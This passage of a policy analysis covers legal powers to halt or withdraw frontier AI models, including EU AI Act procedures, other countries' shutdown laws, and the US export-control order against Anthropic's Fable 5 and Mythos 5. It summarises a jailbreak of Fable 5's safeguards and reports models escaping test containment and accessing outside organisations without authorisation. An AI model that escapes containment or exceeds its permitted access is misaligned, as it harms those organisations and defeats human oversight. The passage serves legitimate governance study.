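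- It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.
- It might combine a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that does.

A spending test also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, as a law that applied only to models with those abilities would. It takes longer to go out of date, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

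This seems right for inspections, security and the duty to build shutdown controls. It is less helpful for seizure, because an order to take or stop something must identify it, and a rule about a company does not cover someone who buys or steals its model. SB 53 already mixes the two approaches. It applies to a developer because of the size of its model, but a large developer's duties extend to its cybersecurity and internal use of models.

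### Political favouritism and the position of large firms

Letting officials stop models based on risk gives them a lot of discretion, which they could use to reward friends or punish critics. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, which accepts that the dangers are serious, raises this objection to the Sanders and Casar bill, under which a Cabinet-level agency would decide which advanced systems may proceed. Its comparison with the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak proves little, but the concern about politics is reasonable because the president chooses Cabinet members.

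Favouritism is also a risk without a statute. According to Perez, the government never published the Fable 5 order or stated its legal basis, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it treated Anthropic fairly. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process. A law that set written criteria, treated all developers above its threshold equally and provided for quick court review would leave less room for abuse than improvised orders do.

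Another proposal is to give the job to a self-regulatory organisation, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. In Lawfare's version, every frontier developer would have to obey the organisation's rules, and could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development. Lawfare's answer is to design the organisation's governance and supervision carefully. That may work for routine standards, but it is harder to imagine the organisation ordering its largest member to shut down its main product.

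Whether a special class entrenches large firms depends on the duties attached to it. The thresholds in California and New York exempt small companies, so reporting rules mainly burden the leaders. Requiring federal approval before deployment, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, is more likely to protect the leaders. A newcomer would need approval just as it caught up, while the leaders could spread the cost over a much larger business. Raus also argues that a ban would hold American companies back while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek carry on. The bill's sponsors want international agreements and export controls to prevent this, but those would take years to negotiate. This objection hardly applies to the Kill Switch bill, since keeping an off switch does not slow research.

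### When cheaper models catch up

The hardest problem with treating advanced AI as a separate class is that models outside the class come to have the same dangerous abilities. California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months and chip prices stay the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four, which a university department could afford.

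If training advanced AI stopped being expensive, regulators would lose the advantages of having only a few firms to supervise. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the conditions that made training easy to track belonged to a period when AI progress came mainly from bigger training runs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body develop a definition of advanced AI that follows capabilities as they change. This would keep the definition up to date, but it would not make it easier to find everyone who has a cheap model with a dangerous ability.

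Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They say that strict limits on possessing and using powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of advanced models. The strict class would then be most useful between an ability's first appearance and its spread, when a few companies hold the only copies and an order to stop can still reach all of them. Society could use that time to repair the weaknesses that the ability exposes. At the rate above, the period may last only a year or two, and it could end much sooner if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

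## Withdrawing AI from the market under safety laws

Product-safety law lets a regulator take a dangerous toy or machine off the market without first suing its maker, and the EU AI Act extends this approach to AI. National authorities oversee most AI systems, and the European Commission oversees general-purpose models.

### How the EU removes an ordinary AI system

Suppose a small company sells an app that undresses people in photographs. The Act has prohibited such apps since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a national market-surveillance authority to evaluate an AI system if the authority has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority sets a shorter deadline. Article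 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation.

If the company does not do enough, the authority must ban or restrict the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the Act prohibits the system, as it does with the photo app. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and authorities in the other countries must restrict the app too.

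If someone objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide whether to uphold the measure within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited system. If it upholds the measure, every member state must act against the system. If it rejects the measure, the country that imposed it must withdraw it.

The neighbouring articles cover less typical cases. Article 80 lets an authority challenge a company that has wrongly claimed its system is not high-risk. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority can make the company remove the danger, but Perez notes that other member states do not have to follow, even if the Commission approves the measure. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as missing technical documents, which can lead to a ban or recall if the company does not correct them.

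For customers who already have the app, the authority needs a recall, which under the Act can mean returning the system to its supplier, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company that runs the system on its own servers can cut off access. If customers have installed the program on their own computers, the company needs an update or licence check that can disable it. Without one, the company can only ask customers to delete the program.

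The EU's general market-surveillance regulation of 2019, which also applies to AI systems, goes further because its corrective measures include destroying a product or otherwise making it inoperable. No authority appears to have used this power against an AI model. A company could object that the product is the app and not the model's weights, especially if the same weights also run lawful products.

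### What the 2026 amendments changed

The removal procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now authorities can use it to enforce only a few rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, an authority cannot recall an applicant-ranking program for breaking those requirements. It can already use the procedure against prohibited systems and against those that break the Act's transparency rules, such as a chatbot that does not tell users it is a machine.

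Even after those dates, Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, exempts many high-risk systems because they were already on the market. They lose the exemption if their design later changes significantly. The amendments also let a company keep selling new copies of the same model of system. A program for recruiters launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying, as long as its supplier doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

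The amendments also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority, including withdrawal and recall. A national authority that has suspicions about one of these systems can only ask the AI Office to act, and may wait four months to hear whether it will.

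Grok appears to qualify on both grounds, since xAI built it on its own model and offers it on X. The Amsterdam court had to rely on data-protection law and a general duty of care, but the new prohibition explicitly covers child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. It applies both to systems made to produce such material and to those that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without adequate safeguards.

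The AI Office can also impose larger penalties than the Amsterdam court did. If a company ignores the Office's order, it can be fined up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with €3.65 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €500,000 a day, five times what each company faces under the Amsterdam order. The article sets no overall cap.

### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

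The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model itself. It can then ask for one of three kinds of measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*:

- steps to comply with the Act
- measures to reduce a systemic risk
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

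Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may, but need not, open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue in court that withdrawal, the harshest measure, cannot require the least evidence, and EU law's general requirement of proportionality would support that argument.

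Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A fine does not take the model off the market. Under Article 79, a national authority can ban a system if the company fails to act, but Article 93 gives the Commission no equivalent power over a model. The AI Office might still be able to ban the developer's own chatbot, because that is an AI system, but it would need grounds that apply to the chatbot and not only to the model.

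The Act's definition of recall mentions only systems, so it is also unclear what recalling a model means. A developer can end customers' access to a model if it has kept the weights private. If it has published them, it can stop offering downloads but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to take similar measures on their own initiative. Companies that sign its safety chapter judge a model's systemic risks themselves and promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model if they do not find those risks acceptable.

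### The Commission's first steps

The European Commission has not yet restricted or withdrawn a model. In guidance on its new powers, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to send written questions to providers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

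The AI Office then turned to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face break-in, and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a press report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three European policy organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to be ready to go as far as market removal. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans to open formal proceedings that month or in January.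 A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not cover the testing phase, but said they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission, but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

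Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawal would be the wrong remedy for an escape like the one at Hugging Face, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that it never put on the market. The Commission would have to demand better containment instead.

### The stop button and the weights

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Because of the amendments, this requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The system's user, such as a hospital or employer, assigns a person to oversee the system, and the button is for that person. The user must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system could create a risk even when used as instructed.

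Perez points out that no public authority may press an AI system's stop button. To stop a running system, an authority must order a recall, which somebody at the company must then carry out. Under the EU AI Act, companies have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type, so the authority may not hear of the problem until the harm is done. The Act doesn't define a safe state or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

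There is a good reason to let users control the shutdown of an AI system. A hospital knows which patients depend on the system and what staff must do once it is off, while an inspector may not. But a user may also lose money by stopping, and it judges the risk against instructions written by its supplier. An authority could order the shutdown and leave the hospital to carry it out safely, though the authority would need to learn of the danger sooner than current reporting deadlines require.

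Withdrawal and recall under Article 93 do not require the developer to delete its weights either. The developer could keep using the model internally or selling access outside the EU. Because the weights still exist, a mistaken withdrawal is easy to reverse. But the measure protects people in Europe only from the model's use there, so an agent running on a server on another continent can still attack a European company.

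### Powers in Vietnam, South Korea and China

Vietnam gives its officials more direct power. Under its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, developers and suppliers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and must notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a temporary suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail in these duties.

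Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm. It can therefore shut down an older system before any incident, but a newer one only after an incident.

Unusually, South Korea has an emergency shutdown power that does not depend on a breach of the law. It comes from a 2020 amendment to the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general law on digital technology. To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, the head of any central government agency can require developers, suppliers or users to activate an emergency shutdown. They must comply unless they have good cause not to.

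The science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it never had to build. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body responsible for it, would work in an emergency.

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not solve this. It lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to make the shutdown work.

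China's powers mainly target unlawful content. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a problem or the circumstances are serious. Rules in force since July 2026 cover AI that imitates human interaction, such as companion chatbots. They require a company that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop its service and keep the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new registrations or the service itself, and can order the service to stop if the company refuses to make corrections. These powers would work well against a company with users in China, but they close only the service, so the model remains available for other uses.

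### How common binding stop rules are

Seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey have binding rules on stopping AI systems: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law, two instruments each from South Korea and China, and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, a rule that has little to do with dangerous AI.

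Perez counted a rule if it lets an authority order an interruption to an AI system or the service through which people use it, or if it obliges a company to carry out such an interruption or make one possible. An order to end a violation also counted if the company might have to stop supplying the system to obey it, which is how South Korea's AI Basic Act qualified. The survey excluded suspensions of a single user, bans on particular outputs, and laws about older activities that now involve AI. It therefore omits a Texas law that lets officials suspend an unsafe driverless vehicle's authorisation.

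The figure of seven out of forty understates how common such rules are. The forty include 13 very similar American state laws on companion chatbots, as well as company policies and technical standards that were not meant to bind anyone. If the chatbot laws count as one and only national and regional instruments are included, the figure is seven out of sixteen.

However, few of the seven would help in an emergency. Perez finds that only the EU's law, Vietnam's law and South Korea's older law provide for stopping a system while it is running, and the EU leaves this step to private companies. Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding rule in the survey that applies to the general-purpose model on which a system is built.

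### From halt to return

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because regulators had to decide both when to ground it and how it could return to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the last major aviation regulator to ground it, two days after China and a day after Europe.

Investigators traced the problem to flight-control software and how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots. Certification had also failed to catch it. Boeing therefore had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review the design again, because replacing a part would not have been enough. The FAA did not set a return date in advance, and the ban lasted about 20 months.

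The same agency had grounded another Boeing model, the 787, in 2013 after two battery incidents. It let those planes fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases, the aircraft could return to service once there was evidence that the danger was gone, even if the accident investigation was unfinished.

AI law covers parts of this sequence. Article 79 lets a company bring its system into compliance instead of withdrawing it, and Vietnam's agencies can order a reassessment. But Perez found no AI law that fully specifies when a stopped system may run again. Deciding this would be harder for a model than for an aircraft. The FAA could approve a specific software change and check that every plane had it. But retraining a model to remove one dangerous behaviour may alter others, so a regulator might need to test the whole model again before allowing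 it back.

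## National-security powers and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's procedure for withdrawing a general-purpose model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect. Without going to court, it issued an order to Anthropic that took two of the world's most capable models offline for 18 days.

### From release to return

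Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use AI to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public but used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to screen for dangerous requests. Perez explains that the classifiers diverted questions touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

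Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened it with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. So the bypass that Amazon then discovered may have been only part of the reason for the order.

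Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

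Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its key sentence. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes. Anthropic could still serve Americans, but it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

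On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

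In the letter of 30 June, which Mint quotes, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and on releases of current and future models. The company had also trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers early access to new models and computing power for joint research.

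These terms are less specific than the repairs regulators required before the 737 MAX could fly again. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the detailed commitments are secret, and that the letter doesn't set criteria for reimposing the controls or provide for a hearing or appeal.

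### The dispute over the bypass

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post in which David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the government's side. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks thought any bypass had to be serious because the safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos's hacking abilities. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the export controls a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

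Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also said it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable 5, although another source close to the company told Axios only that officials had known of the release and had not objected.

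Anthropic's later tests support its account of the findings. In one case, Fable 5 had found a flaw and also written code showing how to exploit it, which the company's first statement did not mention. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

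These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless in themselves, but they do not fully address the government's worry about what else people might get from the underlying model if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any of Mythos's special abilities, and the government has published no evidence that it did. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

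Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no current model meets that standard, so an authority that applied it consistently would have to stop them all. Anthropic instead proposed grading each jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first two criteria.

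### The "is informed" letter

Export controls usually work from a list, which companies check to see whether they need a licence to send a product to a given country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, can also inform a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. This "is informed" letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

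One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services would want a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the finding of risk had a factual basis. But that risk is a weak reason to require a licence for a user in Canada, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using this ground against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

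The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. It suits a worldwide order better, but Congress limited the power to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

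### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Even a correctly issued letter can require a licence only for an export or a transfer. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are not treated as foreign persons. If an engineer in San Francisco gave a copy of a controlled model's weights to a colleague from India on a temporary visa, that would be an export to India.

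In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the easiest part of a model to bring under export law, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable 5. A control on them would therefore have affected the company's foreign employees and hardly any of its customers. It might also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass.

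Rozenshtein suggests that, for ordinary users, the export could be the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained to someone abroad how to build such software, the explanation might be an export. This argument supports a ban on dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein concluded that the government had a plausible legal framework but that the facts were unclear.

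Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a later essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. It notes that Lutnick's letter was directed at the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. It also argues that letting people use a model does not "release" it. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5's users see its replies, but not its weights, architecture or source code.

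Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, and that Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may work much better than reverse engineering. But the rule concerns the release of the technology that makes a model work, and distillation reproduces only what the model can do.

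BIS's own past statements also make the government's case harder. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the agency's website when the firm wrote. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. An agency can change its interpretation of a statute, but a court would expect reasons, and Lutnick's letter contained none on this point.

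Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It raises a free-speech question, among others, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected expression. The narrower objection, that Anthropic's customers never received any technology, looks stronger because a judge could accept it without deciding a constitutional question. Commerce lifted the controls a week after a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over them, and no court appears to have decided whether remote use is an export.

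### A seizure without taking anything

The government took no hardware or files, and Anthropic still owned both models. But for 18 days the company could not sell them and most of its customers could not use them, as if federal marshals had removed the servers. In some respects the letter worked better than a physical seizure. Officers with a warrant would have had to find every machine running the models, including those belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also offered Fable 5. Because Anthropic controlled access to the models on all of these machines, Lutnick only had to write to Anthropic, which complied in less than five hours.

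Anthropic had fewer legal safeguards than the owner of a seized laptop. Even after a trade-secret seizure without notice, a court promptly holds a hearing. Lutnick set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the restrictions had no end date and no judge reviewed them at the outset. In practice, Anthropic got its models back through daily talks with the officials who had restricted them.

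If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans would have kept access to both models and the order would have resembled an ordinary trade restriction. Developers that build nationality checks would lose less from a similar order in future, but they would have to collect identity documents from millions of people.

This method depends on a single company controlling access, so it would not work on an open-weight model. Export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exemption for Fable 5, but the argument seems weak because the public could never obtain a copy of the model, only use it.

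The government restricted OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of partners that officials had approved. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The company released the model more widely in early July.

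Perez traces the government's influence over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements the company first signed in 2024. Nobody publicly threatened OpenAI with prosecution, and its customers did not lose a service they already relied on. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it argued. One person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk a fight with the White House. OpenAI's agreement to the GPT-5.6 request is consistent with that prediction, though the company might have agreed anyway.

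### Compelling a company to supply its model

Export controls restrict access to a model, while the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the government make a company supply its products. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

The least controversial power in the Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. An AI company would have to serve the Pentagon first, but with the same service that everyone else buys. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has rarely used it since. A broad reading of that power might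 let a president reserve most of a developer's computing capacity for defence work, leaving too little to run the model for the public.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) bases its analysis of Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth on whether the government was demanding the same Claude on different terms or a different Claude. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use, the government would argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on new terms of sale. Anthropic would reply that the limits were part of its service and that it sold unrestricted access to nobody. A regulation under the Act lets companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers neither argument decisive but thinks the broad wording of the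 allocation power slightly favours the government.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards would be much harder to defend, because the result would look like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress had wanted to force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make, it would have said so clearly. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could argue that training a model involves editorial choices, so compulsory retraining would force it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects those choices.

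The FBI met a similar obstacle in 2016, when a New York magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. It relied on a general statute about court orders, but the Defense Production Act gives the government a firmer basis because Congress wrote it to compel production. Compulsory retraining would also be hard to supervise. Officials could check that Anthropic had delivered a model, but they might not be able to tell whether reluctant engineers had done the work properly.

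Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Anthropic did not have to do this. When the talks failed, the administration instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is contesting in court. Rozenshtein found the label hard to reconcile with the threat to use the Act, since the government was treating Claude both as a danger to the military and as something it could not do without. At that time, the Act had been extended only through September 2026, so any use after that depends on whether Congress has renewed it.

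### Emergency economic powers and outright takeover

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Most American sanctions are based on it. It covers services more clearly than export law does, and the Treasury already uses it to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia.

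The Harvard Law Review essay nevertheless argues that this statute is an even weaker basis for the Fable 5 order. Congress excluded "informational materials" from it, and a model's answers may fall within that exception. The president would also need a suitable emergency. The nearest existing one, declared in 2019, concerns foreign technology coming into the United States, whereas Fable 5 is American technology that foreigners were using. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of broad claims under the statute and struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

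These powers would be more useful against a foreign developer. The Treasury could freeze the American servers and accounts of a sanctioned Chinese AI company, but copies of its models in China would keep running. The company would still own the frozen property. The statute permits confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part. The government therefore cannot use it to confiscate the weights of an American company such as Anthropic.

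The main precedent for taking over an entire company is also from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, holding that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property in this way and that Truman had it from neither. Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power in 1947 and decided against it.

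A president who took over an AI developer without a statute would face the same objection, even in a real emergency. The Military Selective Service Act might provide the missing authority. It allows the president to take possession of a plant or other facility if its owner refuses a compulsory order for supplies for the armed forces. The government must pay fair compensation. But the law covers "articles or materials", and Congress wrote it with factories in mind. The government would have to persuade a court that access to an AI model counts as an article, and it could use the power only to obtain military supplies, not to shut down a model it considered dangerous.

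A takeover would give the government a working copy of the weights, which the Fable 5 letter did not. To run the model, the government would also need suitable chips and staff who knew how to use them. A steelworker in 1952 could do the same job for Sawyer as for the company. The government would need AI researchers to improve the model or repair its safeguards, but they could resign and work elsewhere.

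### What the executive order and the Accord authorise

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order sets up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models, and the White House text states that it does not create any compulsory licensing.

Spencer Fane sees a striking tension between this promise and the Fable 5 letter, which required a licence under threat of prosecution. The criticism is fair politically, but the promise and the letter are legally compatible because the disclaimer applies only to the section that contains it, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order therefore neither authorised the letter nor prevented it. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That could lead to more search warrants and forfeitures, but it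 does not create a power to stop a model.

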